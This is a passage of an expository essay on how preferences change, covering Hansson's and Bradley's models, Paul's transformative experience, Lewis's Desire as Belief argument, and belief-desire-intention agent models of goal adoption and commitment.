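| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
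| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's rule excludes the last ranking but leaves a tie between the other two. Hansson breaks the tie by letting the modeller specify which options have been "loosened". If the Afghan meal was a disappointment, only comparisons with Afghan food should change, which gives the top ranking. If the Chinese meal was a pleasant surprise, the result is the middle one. With four restaurants, someone who comes to prefer their third choice to their first has twelve possible new rankings.

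Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revising them takes effort, existing preferences may preserve the results of reasoning the agent has since forgotten, and long-term plans need some stability. But an agent can have good reason to make a larger change. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have similar chefs, someone who now ranks Chinese food above one may well rank it above the other. Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's model does not easily accommodate such reasons.

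Grüne-Yanoff mainly criticises Bradley's generalised conditioning. To use it, we have to say how desirable each restaurant has become, which already settles the ranking we wanted to work out. He finds this requirement unrealistic because people often start with one changed comparison, such as a new favourite between two of the 23 items on a lunch menu. He also objects that the model has no measure of how similar two sets of preferences are, so it cannot favour the smaller change.

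Bradley suggested a measure that adds up how far the desirabilities move. But when the restaurants are evenly spaced in desirability, it makes all three new rankings equally distant from the old one. Another measure counts how many restaurants receive a new number. This works for three restaurants, but in the case with four it counts moving the favourite to the bottom as a minimal change, even though this reverses three comparisons and other rankings reverse only two.

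A defender of Bradley can answer that the ambiguity comes from leaving out information the model is designed to use. Suppose the restaurants were worth 3, 2 and 1. If the Chinese restaurant rises to 4, the middle ranking follows, and if the Afghan one falls to 0, the top ranking follows. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that his comparison puts the Bayesian model at a disadvantage by ignoring its richer inputs. This answer helps an agent who knows how much they enjoyed each meal, but not an observer who has seen only one changed choice and so can't tell which of the agent's other preferences have changed.

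The reply also doesn't cover agents who have never compared some of the options. Bradley represents unsettled preferences by treating the agent as a group of "avatars", each with its own complete set of desirabilities. If every avatar prefers A to B and B to C, every avatar must prefer A to C, even if the agent has never compared A with C. The preferences to be preserved in the model can then include one that the agent never had.

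### Why an experience changes one person and not another

Hansson's model takes the first change as given. Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model of when it happens. In their example, two students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. Both already know that patients die when they witness a patient's death. Doyle then switches to physics, but Paris stays in medicine.

They suggest that the students differ in how *committed* they are to the preference. Commitment is how hard a preference is to dislodge, which is different from how strong it is. A fickle lover has a strong preference that doesn't last. Most people would do little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but only something like a conversion to a religion of poverty would reverse that preference.

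In the model, an experience favours certain new preferences and has an intensity. Among the rankings that include the new preferences, the agent considers the one that gives up the smallest total commitment. The agent adopts it only if

intensity of the experience ≥ total commitment given up

The patient's death has an intensity of 7, which is greater than Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine (6) but less than Paris's (8), so only Doyle changes his mind.

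Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge that the model needs a common scale for experiences and commitments, and that measuring either will be difficult. They suggest roughly measuring an experience's intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Any measure must be independent of the choice the model is meant to explain. If our only evidence that Paris was more committed were that she stayed in medicine, the model would fit every possible result, as the redescribed cups of tea did.

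### Options nobody had thought of

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She has a delicious soup, asks what is in it, learns that it contains turmeric, and immediately takes a liking to the spice. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, and fish to soup without turmeric. Ordinary conditionalisation cannot represent this change, because she had no earlier credence or preference about turmeric to update.

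The problem is worse when nobody can list the options in advance. In the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, a player may offer clay for wood now, plus wheat later if the other player doesn't block them. Players can attach an unlimited range of conditions, so they have to revise their preferences about game positions as unexpected offers arrive.

Bradley extends his model to such discoveries with a rule that an agent who becomes aware of new options should keep their old attitudes *given* the old options. This fits the turmeric case, since she still prefers fish if there is no turmeric. But the rule doesn't determine how much she should like the new soup. The example also doesn't show that a final goal has changed. Perhaps she always wanted a certain kind of flavour and has only now found out where to get it. Cadilhac and colleagues themselves note that we could count the discovery as a change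 of belief.

Their example of a smoker is harder to explain by belief. A man likes smoking but gives it up for his health and to stop his friends nagging him. At first he still craves cigarettes, but after months without them he finds smoking repellent, although he has learned nothing new about it. Stigler and Becker might say that abstaining has changed what he gets out of a cigarette. That could explain why he needs fewer cigarettes, but it is less clear how it would explain an aversion.

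### Experiences that teach and change at once

As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach you what something is like, which you could not have learned any other way, and also change your core preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Trying durian for the first time also teaches you something you could not have imagined, but it probably won't change your core preferences.

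Paul concludes that prospective parents cannot make the usual calculation of expected utility. They don't know what being a parent would be like for them, so they cannot assign it a value to compare with that of remaining childless. Statistics about other parents are too coarse to supply this value. Some cases are easier, since nobody needs to imagine an amputation without anaesthetic in detail to know that it would be terrible. Paul proposes that prospective parents decide by how much they want to discover what the new life is like, which she calls its *revelatory value*.

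Critics reply that people also have reasons for having children that don't depend on what it feels like. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson argue that Paul's problem arises mainly for "texture fetishists", who judge an outcome largely by the experience of it. They add that revelatory value itself doesn't seem to depend on how an experience feels, although Paul had set aside other kinds of value.

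The dispute about stable tastes is hard to settle because the learning and the change of preference happen together. A new parent who starts to put family before career may have discovered something they would always have valued, or may have come to value something new. We could distinguish these explanations for the university applicants by restoring the old belief and seeing whether the old choice returned. We can't do that with a parent, because they cannot go back to not knowing what it is like to have a child.

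## Can believing that something is good determine how much it is wanted?

The new parent may come to believe that family life is good, and also come to want it for its own sake. The philosopher David Hume denied that a belief could produce such a desire by itself. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". He was rejecting the common view that reason and passion fight for control and that virtuous people let reason win. His passions include calm desires as well as violent ones.

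Hume did give beliefs some influence. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste delicious stops longing for it once they learn that it doesn't. Someone who takes a step as a means to an end becomes indifferent to the step when they learn that it won't work. The Florida and toothpaste cases have the same structure. In *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) puts Hume's claim in the language of decision theory. He reads Hume as saying that our actions serve our values according to our credences.

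### Why beliefs and desires seem separate

Modern followers of Hume often argue from *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recount Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change his list. Beliefs are supposed to be like the detective's list, and desires like the shopper's. If so, it is hard to see how one state of mind could be both a belief and a desire.

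Sobel and Copp reject this way of defining belief and desire. Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, accepts the contrast but argues that one state can play both roles if it plays each towards a different proposition. He holds that wanting to do something just is believing that you have a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of doing it. If you want to read a novel, your state of mind should match the facts about whether you have a reason to read it, and it also moves you to read it.

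This view would explain why desires respond to evidence. Gregory observes that if someone asks whether you want their spare plane ticket to China, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. A Humean can explain this too, because you presumably already like good food and want the ticket as a means to it.

The obvious objection is that people often fail to want what they believe is good. Gregory discusses Sally, who knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking but still smokes. He replies that Sally does want to stop, and would say so if anyone asked which she preferred, but her desire fails to motivate her. He compares this to beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always. This is a reasonable description of many smokers. But it means that, even if beliefs about reasons are desires, knowing what Sally believes would not tell us what she will do.

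### Lewis's formula

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) starts with a hiring decision. A department must choose between Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, such as your desire to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, such as your desire to hire the best candidate, but that both kinds can move people.

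So the case alone does not settle whether a belief or a cold desire moved you. The anti-Humean has a stronger claim available, that a rational person's desires always match their beliefs about what is good. Lewis calls this *Desire as Belief* and writes it as an equation. In the notation used earlier,

des(A) = P(A is good)

Here desirability runs from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that A would be good must give A a desirability of 0.7.

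Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that some Humeans could accept this equation. It is a requirement on rational people, and it doesn't imply that beliefs and desires are the same or that everyone's desires match their beliefs. Someone who thinks that goodness depends on our desires could also accept it, by reading "A is good" as "A would satisfy my desires". If Lewis is right that the equation fails, anyone who accepts it has as much to explain as his anti-Humean opponents.

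### Where the formula breaks down

Suppose a resident is wondering whether the council will close her street to cars. Her credence that it will is 1/2, and so is her credence that closing it would be good. She regards the two questions as independent, so each combination has a credence of 1/4:

| | Closing it would be good | Closing it would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The street closes | 1/4 | 1/4 |
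| The street stays open | 1/4 | 1/4 |

By Desire as Belief, the closure has a desirability of 1/2. A councillor whom she trusts completely then tells her that at least one of two things is true: the street will close, or closing it would be good. This rules out the bottom right-hand cell. She conditionalises, so each remaining cell now has a credence of 1/3, and her credence that closing the street would be good rises to

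1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

Desire as Belief now requires the closure to have a desirability of 2/3. But only worlds in which the street closes count towards its desirability. The councillor's news ruled out none of these worlds and left the proportions in the top row unchanged, so the desirability of the closure is still 1/2, and the equation, which held before the news, now fails.

Weakening the equation to "roughly equal" doesn't help. Suppose the resident's credences had started at 0.01 that the street would close and 0.1 that closing it would be good. After the same news, the second credence would rise to about 0.92, but the desirability of the closure would still be 0.1.

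Lewis reaches the same result in a slightly different way, using a principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call *Invariance*. According to Invariance, learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. If Desire as Belief holds both before and after the resident learns that the street will close, then learning this cannot change her credence that closing it would be good. The two propositions must therefore be independent. They were independent in the table, but they aren't after the councillor's news, because her credence that closing the street would be good is now 2/3, but 1/2 given that the street closes.

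The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The resident updates her credences by conditionalisation.
- Desire as Belief holds in every rational state of mind, including the one she is in after the news.
- Invariance is true.
- "Closing the street would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the news.
- She can learn what the councillor told her and nothing else.

The conflict also requires her to have been uncertain at first, both about whether the street would close and about whether closing it would be good. If she had been sure of either, the conflict might not have arisen.

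### Does learning that something is true change its value?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. They treat desirability as news value, measured on the scale where all certainties have the same value. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, learning that you will is hardly exciting. Invariance also fails if we measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it, since nobody would give up anything to bring about something that is already the case. Bradley and Stefánsson find a similar thought in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they don't have.

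The argument from news value depends on that choice of scale. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) reconstructs Lewis's argument and shows that Invariance follows if we keep the utility of every complete world fixed. Invariance fails if we instead reset the scale after each piece of news so that certainties always have the same value.

Resetting the scale gives Desire as Belief a strange consequence. Suppose one person learns for certain that a friend has recovered from an illness, and another learns that a friend has died. On the reset scale, each event now has the desirability of a certainty. If that value is the same for both people, Desire as Belief implies that the first is exactly as confident that the recovery was good as the second is that the death was good. Bradley and Stefánsson can say that the ranking of worlds hasn't changed, and that the first person still prefers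 the recovery to a death. But then they have to accept that the content of claims about goodness changes as people learn things. So giving up Invariance blocks Lewis's argument, but it doesn't save Desire as Belief if "good" keeps a fixed meaning.

Lewis argued that an anti-Humean must accept Invariance because a complete description of a world includes what is good in it. His example is a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. He gives this case almost no credence but says he must value it highly, since pain is good in it by stipulation. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that his argument requires descriptions of worlds that include how good those worlds are. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that such descriptions exist.

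In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) divide each world into its ordinary facts and its facts about value. They argue that Desire as Belief and Invariance can hold together for ordinary propositions if an agent's credences about the two kinds of fact are independent and the agent learns only ordinary facts. This doesn't cover the councillor's news, which mixes the two kinds.

This is a severe restriction. Suppose that the council usually closes streets only when that is for the best. News of a closure is then evidence that the closure is good, so ordinary facts and facts about value are not independent. Bradley and List accept that such cases exist, but they think Invariance is implausible in them, because learning that the council has closed the street could easily change how we evaluate the closure. An anti-Humean who wants beliefs about value to respond to ordinary evidence,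 including what other people choose, must therefore give up either Invariance or the equation.

Williams has a related doubt about the last assumption in the list. He suggests that even if people should update by conditionalisation, there are some propositions a person could not coherently learn in isolation. The resident could surely hear the councillor's sentence, but perhaps she could not take it in without also reconsidering whether closing the street would be good.

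### Letting "good" change its meaning

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) accept that Lewis's argument refutes the equation he wrote down, but argue that it doesn't refute a version in which "good" is *indexical*. An indexical word, such as "I", refers to different things on different occasions. If "good" means "in line with my present standards", for example, the sentence "closing the street would be good" can express a different proposition after the resident's attitudes change. The resident now has a credence of 2/3 in the proposition the sentence used to express, but might have a credence of 1/2 in the one it now expresses, which would restore the equation.

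Lewis considered this move and thought it too easy. If the agent's credences range widely enough, some proposition will always have a credence equal to A's desirability, but that gives us no reason to read the proposition as "A is objectively good". Hájek and Pettit answer that the move succeeds even if it is easy, and that it is not just a trick to avoid Lewis's result, because several existing theories of ethics already make evaluative words indexical. G. E. Moore, for example, described a view on which "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it.

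A familiar difficulty for such theories is that two people who disagree about whether the closure is good would only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people could still have something to argue about if they assume their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude would then be a sign that someone had made a mistake.

However, Moore's kind of theory may not help anyone who wants beliefs to revise basic values. If believing that something is good is believing that I approve of it, the belief seems to be about an attitude I already have. Hájek and Pettit's account of the word "right" is more promising. On one version, the right act for a person is the one that produces the most good by that person's own credences, where "good" means the same for everyone. What is right for someone then changes with their evidence, and a rational person's desires could change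 with it.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, objects to the table itself. He accepts Invariance for the sake of argument. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially true that it would be good for something good to happen, so Desire as Belief gives H a desirability of 1 and its opposite a desirability of 0. Campbell then derives the following:

P(A is good) = P(H | A)

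In other words, the resident's credence that closing the street would be good must always equal her credence that something good happens, given that it closes. The councillor's news doesn't change this conditional credence. Campbell concludes that her credence that closing the street would be good cannot change either, and that Lewis begged the question by using a table in which it could change.

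But if "closing the street would be good" is true in some possible worlds and false in others, ruling out only worlds where it is false must raise its credence. Campbell's result therefore implies that it isn't an ordinary proposition of this kind. Lewis had argued in separate work on "if" sentences that no proposition can have a credence that always matches a given conditional credence. Campbell expects this reply, and says that it would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave and that philosophers dispute the earlier results. Even so, he seems to have done more to explain why the equation fails for ordinary propositions than to save it.

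### Causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and suggest several ways to avoid it. One is to measure desire with causal decision theory, which weights worlds by what would happen if A were true. On this measure, Invariance can fail without any change of scale. For example, when the smoker who believes Fisher's gene theory learns that they will continue to smoke, they become more confident that they have the harmful version of the gene, so the causal value of continuing falls.

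Williams replies that a similar argument still works for some agents. A smoker who already knows which version of the gene they have, and is certain how everything else depends on what they do, gets no evidence about either from learning that they will smoke. Their causal weights are therefore the same as their ordinary conditional credences, and Lewis's reasoning applies again. Desire as Belief is supposed to hold for all rational agents, so it is false if it fails for these agents.

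Williams finds one version of causal decision theory in which the equation can hold. This version works out what would happen if A were true by *imaging*, which moves the credence of each world to the most similar world in which A is true. The equation then holds if "A is good" means "if A were true, G would be true", for some fixed proposition G.

Williams argues that this version gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets if you toss a fair coin a very large number of times, but sends you to hell if it lands heads every time. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some theories of "if" sentences, including Lewis's and Williams's own, it is true that if you tossed the coin, it would not land heads every time. Imaging then gives no weight to hell, so it recommends playing for the extra sweet. A calculation using the actual chances recommends refusing, if hell is bad enough.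 The example depends on those theories, as Williams acknowledges, but he expects similar trouble wherever imaging departs from the known chances.

### Wanting things by their expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson give a separate reason to abandon Lewis's simple equation. Suppose that your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are 95 per cent confident that saving Ann would be good, and equally confident about Bob. You find it twice as desirable that both survive as that only one does, so you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. Desire as Belief gives Ann's rescue a desirability of 0.95, so the rescue of both should have a desirability of 1.9. But desirability on this view equals a credence, and no credence can be greater than 1. By the same reasoning, with six friends in the water, you could be at most about 17 per cent confident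 that saving any one of them would be good.

The equation confuses how sure you are that something is good with how good you think it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person should instead want things in proportion to their expected goodness:

des(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

Saving both friends can now be much more desirable than saving one, even if you are almost certain that each rescue would be good. The credences in this formula are conditional on A, so news that rules out only worlds where A is false doesn't change them. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula is Jeffrey's own definition of desirability, with the worlds grouped by how good they are. If the groups stay fixed, the formula implies Invariance, so Bradley and Stefánsson let the groups change as the agent learns. An agent who instead keeps the utilities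 of worlds fixed can use Broome's formula unchanged.

On this view, beliefs about value can change what someone wants even if their beliefs about ordinary facts stay the same. Suppose a voter knows what a ban on a cruel fishing method would do, but is unsure whether the suffering of fish matters. If it matters, the world is good to degree 10 with the ban and 0 without it. If it doesn't, the figures are 2 and 4, because the ban makes food more expensive. At first the voter's credence that fish suffering matters is 0.1, whether or not the ban passes:

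with the ban: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

without the ban: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

The voter opposes the ban. A philosophical argument then raises the voter's credence to 0.5. The ban is now worth 6 and its absence is worth 2, so the voter supports the ban.

Lewis's result is compatible with this kind of change. It excludes only a permanent match between how desirable each thing is and the agent's credence in one fixed proposition about whether that thing is good, for agents who meet the other conditions of his argument. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's proposal can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so its defenders must reject at least one of those conditions.

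Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept his formula, because their disagreement is about what makes a world good. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine this, which anti-Humeans deny. According to Campbell, Lewis found one strong version of anti-Humeanism comparatively unproblematic and never tried to refute it. In that version, there is a single objective good, and rational people with the same starting credences and evidence must want the same things. A weaker version holds that each person's beliefs determine their desires, but that two people with the same beliefs may still want different things.

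It is harder to say whether the voter's basic values have changed. A Humean can say that the voter always wanted the world to go well and has only changed their mind about what that involves, so the new concern for fish is a derived preference. An anti-Humean can say that the new belief made the voter care about fish for their own sake, without serving any earlier desire. Restoring the old belief would not tell us who is right, because both would expect the voter to oppose the ban again if a better argument brought the voter's credence back to 0.1.

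## How do beliefs decide which desires become pursued goals?

Most people want far more than they pursue. A voter who comes to want a ban on a cruel fishing method, for example, may do nothing to bring it about. *Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) models describe how an agent gets from wanting something to acting on it. Philosophers use them to explain human action, and computer scientists also use them to build software agents. Unlike language-model agents, these agents usually store their beliefs and goals as explicit lists.

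*Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) gives several reasons why an agent can't simply pick a desire, find an action that would satisfy it, and carry the action out. Desires can conflict, as when someone wants to marry both Ann and Beth. The agent may believe that a desire is impossible to satisfy. The world changes while the agent is acting, and no agent has time to make a new plan at every moment.

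BDI models therefore have agents select among their desires before acting. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), an agent's goals are desires that are consistent with one another and that it believes it can achieve. Its intentions are the goals it has committed to. In this model, an agent need not intend everything it believes will result from what it intends. For example, someone who intends to have a tooth filled need not intend the pain, even if they are certain it will hurt.

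### From desire to action in four stages

The cognitive scientists Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, divide the selection of which desires to pursue into four stages and list the beliefs that matter at each. They use "goal" broadly, for any represented state of the world that could come to guide behaviour, so a desire already counts as a goal. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, gives the example of someone who decides in February to spend Easter on Capri. We can call her Carla and add our own details.

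A goal first becomes *active* because of a motivating belief. Some of these beliefs trigger a goal by association, as when seeing a photograph of Capri might make someone want to go there. Others meet a condition that is part of the goal. Suppose Carla wants to go to Capri whenever she has a week off. When she learns that her office will close for Easter week, she wants to spend Easter on Capri.

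An active goal becomes *pursuable* unless the agent believes that it is impossible, that it is already fulfilled, or that it will come about by itself. Carla believes none of these things. She isn't on Capri, nobody else is going to take her there, and as far as she knows the ferries are running.

A goal becomes *chosen* only if it doesn't seem to require too many resources and the agent prefers it to any goals it conflicts with. Goals can conflict in several ways. Carla wants to go to Capri, but her sister has invited her to Turin for the same week, and she can't be in both places. She would also like a new bicycle, but can't afford both the bicycle and the trip. A week on the nearby island of Ischia would give her the same rest by the sea, so she doesn't need to visit both islands. Beliefs about value and urgency settle these conflicts. Carla thinks that Capri would be the most enjoyable,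 and that the trip can't wait, because the friend who is lending her a flat there is about to sell it.

Carla now has what Castelfranchi calls an intention "in agenda". In February she only turns down her sister and puts the money aside. For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, an intention combines a chosen state of affairs (being on Capri at Easter), a chosen action (taking the train to Naples and then a ferry), and the belief that the action is a means to the state. The action can still be vague. Her goal becomes *executive* once she has a definite means and doesn't believe that she is unable to carry it out or that something she needs is missing. Her intention is then "in action", and she buys the tickets.

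Changing one belief at a time shows what each of them was supporting:

| What Carla learns | Kind of belief | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The office will stay open at Easter | Motivating | It is no longer active, though she still wants to spend her free weeks on Capri |
| No boats will run that week | Possibility | It falls back to a mere desire |
| Her family has already arranged to take her there | Coming about by itself | It falls back to a desire that she expects to see fulfilled |
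| The flat is gone, and hotels cost more than she can spare | Cost | It is still pursuable but no longer chosen |
| The friend isn't selling, and her sister is about to move abroad | Urgency | She chooses Turin, and Capri is still pursuable |
| The train arrives after the last ferry | Means | It is still chosen, and she looks for another route |
| She is too ill to travel until March | Competence | It is still chosen, but she can't act on it yet |
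| Tickets are not on sale yet | Conditions | Her intention goes back from "in action" to "in agenda" |

In several of these rows, Carla gains a belief that blocks the goal rather than losing one that supported it. The second stage requires only that she not believe the trip is impossible, so someone who had never thought about ferries would pass. Castelfranchi's later account is stricter about intentions. A goal counts as one only if the agent believes that she knows, or will find out, how to achieve it, or at least that she will be able to try.

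The stages show where a piece of news has its effect, but not how large the effect is. In the formula for pursuit value, a lower chance of success makes a goal gradually less worth pursuing. In the stage model, a goal with a 1 per cent chance of success still counts as possible, and there is no rule for weighing that chance against the cost.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi also doubt that the order of the stages is fixed, since people often plan before they choose. Carla would struggle to judge what the trip will cost before looking up trains and hotels. They suggest that the sequence may be a simplified reconstruction of processes that run in parallel. If so, the table shows which beliefs a goal depends on, but not the order in which Carla considers them.

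### When goals influence beliefs

These filters would be useless if agents could believe whatever suited their desires. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues argue in *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) that goals may still influence which beliefs an agent keeps when the evidence leaves a tie. Their example is a politician who believes that liberal policies reduce unemployment, that government spending also reduces it, and that lower unemployment would get him re-elected. A reliable source then convinces him that liberal policies won't get him re-elected. He has to give up either the belief that liberal policies reduce unemployment or the belief that lower unemployment would get him re-elected, and he has no evidence to favour one over the other.

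If a politician seeking re-election stops believing that lower unemployment wins elections, he has no way left to pursue his goal. If he instead stops believing that liberal policies lower unemployment, he can still try to lower it through spending. Boella and colleagues recommend giving up the belief in liberal policies, because spending gives him a chance of re-election if lower unemployment does win elections, and if it doesn't, he had no route to re-election in either case. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, which would be to keep believing in liberal policies because he wants them to work.

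But their argument depends only on whether he reaches his goal. If he spends a lot and fails, he is worse off than if he hadn't tried. He could also avoid the problem by staying undecided between the two beliefs and working out the pursuit value of spending. Boella and colleagues defend choosing one set of beliefs as a shortcut for agents that can't keep every possibility in mind.

### Rules for dropping a goal

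Once an agent has adopted a goal, it needs a rule for when to stop pursuing it. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque define commitment by when an agent can drop a goal. In the first version of their rule, as Herzig and Lorini describe it, an agent with a *persistent goal* doesn't give it up before believing that it has achieved the goal or never will.

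Herzig and Lorini object that this is too strong. Suppose Carla is trying to buy a ferry ticket when a friend takes her to Capri by motorboat. She has no ticket, and buying one is still possible, so under the rule she must keep trying. Cohen and Levesque's second version lets the agent drop the goal if some further condition holds, for example that it has already reached the larger goal. This lets Carla stop trying to buy a ticket, but Herzig and Lorini point out that the rule leaves the condition unspecified. Without a specific condition, the rule fits almost any case of giving up, so it predicts little.

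Rao and Georgeff distinguish three degrees of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the goal. If Carla learned that all the boats to Capri were cancelled, she would keep trying to get there if she were blindly committed, but stop if she were single-minded. If she merely came to prefer Turin, she would change her plan only if she were open-minded.

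Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will always eventually believe that it has succeeded. This follows from their assumption that no agent keeps an intention forever, because a blindly committed agent can give up an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded. They acknowledge that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

The programming language GOAL makes blind commitment the default. As de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues explain in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, a GOAL agent has separate databases for beliefs and goals. It can't have a goal that it believes it has already achieved, but its goals may conflict, such as being at home and being at the cinema, because it might achieve them at different times. In their example, a shopping agent whose user wants two books finds each one online, puts it in the cart and pays.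 The agent removes a goal once it believes it has achieved it. If a book is out of print, the agent keeps the goal unless the programmer has included an instruction to drop it.

This affects the test that separates a derived change from a fundamental one by restoring the old beliefs and seeing whether the old behaviour returns. Suppose the user wants only one book. The agent pays, believes that it has bought the book, and deletes the goal. It then learns that the shop has cancelled the order. The agent again believes that it hasn't bought the book, but the goal doesn't return, because in GOAL only an explicit instruction can add a goal. An observer using the test would wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped valuing the book for its own sake.

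### Goals that can come back

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, avoid this kind of loss by keeping the goals that the agent isn't pursuing. Their agent has a list of goals in order of priority, and after every event it recalculates which ones to pursue. It starts with all the futures that are possible given what it knows, and keeps only those in which its first goal is fulfilled. It then narrows these down by the second goal, and so on. If a goal would rule out all the remaining futures, the agent skips it but keeps it on the list.

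In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of preference. It knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with both being rich and being happy, so it chooses to be rich, skips the PhD and chooses to be happy. Then it goes bankrupt, and being rich becomes impossible. When it goes through the list again, it skips wealth, chooses the PhD and therefore has to skip happiness.

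The PhD has returned as a goal even though the agent values it no more than before. The agent has also stopped pursuing happiness, although it hasn't achieved happiness, found it impossible or decided to drop it. None of Cohen and Levesque's basic conditions for giving up a goal applies. The agent's list of priorities is the same as before, though someone who saw only its behaviour might think its values had changed completely.

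The model has no probabilities, so any goal that isn't known to be impossible takes precedence over any lower-ranked goal that conflicts with it. Even a tiny chance of staying rich would have kept the agent from pursuing the PhD. The agent also has knowledge, which is always true, rather than beliefs, which can be false. Khan and Lespérance expect that much of their model would extend to beliefs, but leave this for later work. If it does, an agent that went back to its old course after a false report of bankruptcy would pass the test that the GOAL agent failed.

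### The case for not reconsidering

Khan and Lespérance concede that their agent may waste effort by finding the best set of goals at every step. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. Once Carla has settled on Capri, she can ignore advertisements for Sicily and think about trains.

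Suppose that reconsidering the trip takes Carla 1 unit of effort, and that one time in fifty it would lead her to a plan that is better by 20 units. On average she would gain 20/50 = 0.4, which is less than the effort required, so she should not reconsider. If her circumstances changed so quickly that she would find such a plan one time in ten, she would gain 2 on average, and reconsidering would be worthwhile. But if she made this calculation every time, she would use up the effort she was trying to save. She needs a habit or a simple rule for when to think again, and any such rule will sometimes keep her on a plan that she would have abandoned if she had thought about it.

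Experiments suggest that people resist reconsidering goals they have chosen. In *Intention beyond desire* (2023), participants in navigation games chose between two equally desirable destinations and kept heading for their choice when an agent driven only by its desires would have behaved differently. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review a study in which people chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Adults and children who learned the costs afterwards tended to stay with their choice, although they had not yet worked towards it. In another study, participants increasingly ignored news about alternatives as they got closer to their goal, but still responded when the goal itself lost value.

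Holton and colleagues also note that people can be flexible about means while being rigid about ends. Someone who has decided to make lasagne may drive to another shop for the pasta sheets without considering a different recipe. Rao and Georgeff had found the opposite combination especially interesting, where an agent can change its ends but doesn't reconsider its means once committed to them.

Holton and colleagues argue that such stubbornness is often useful outside the laboratory, even if it can look irrational inside one. It saves mental effort, lets other people rely on us, and protects decisions from temptation. Someone who plans in the morning to cook may briefly prefer a takeaway when walking past one in the evening, and can avoid acting on that preference by not reconsidering the plan.

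If agents don't constantly reconsider, the order in which they learn things affects what they pursue. Suppose Carla hears in January about a trip to Sicily that is slightly better than one to Capri. Her twin hears about it in March, after committing to Capri. By April they have the same beliefs and desires, but Carla is going to Sicily and her twin is going to Capri. To predict what either will do, we need to know what they have already decided as well as what they believe and desire.

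### Where the first desires come from

Most of these models take the original desires as given. Herzig and Lorini remark that desires are not the focus of Cohen and Levesque's theory. The user gives the shopping agent its goals. Khan and Lespérance's agent starts with a ranked list of goals and can add or drop them, but the model doesn't cover why it would. Khan and Lespérance describe a different approach by da Costa Pereira and colleagues, in which rules generate desires from beliefs and other desires, and the agent gives up a desire when no rule supports it any longer. But these rules are also given at the start.

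Paglieri and Castelfranchi go further than most in holding that every goal needs the support of beliefs, even to become active. Hume could accept most of this, because learning that she has a week off makes Carla want to go to Capri at Easter only because she already wants to spend her free weeks there, and the model doesn't explain that earlier wish. They also leave open whether emotions can activate goals, and whether their "value beliefs" are beliefs or just preferences.

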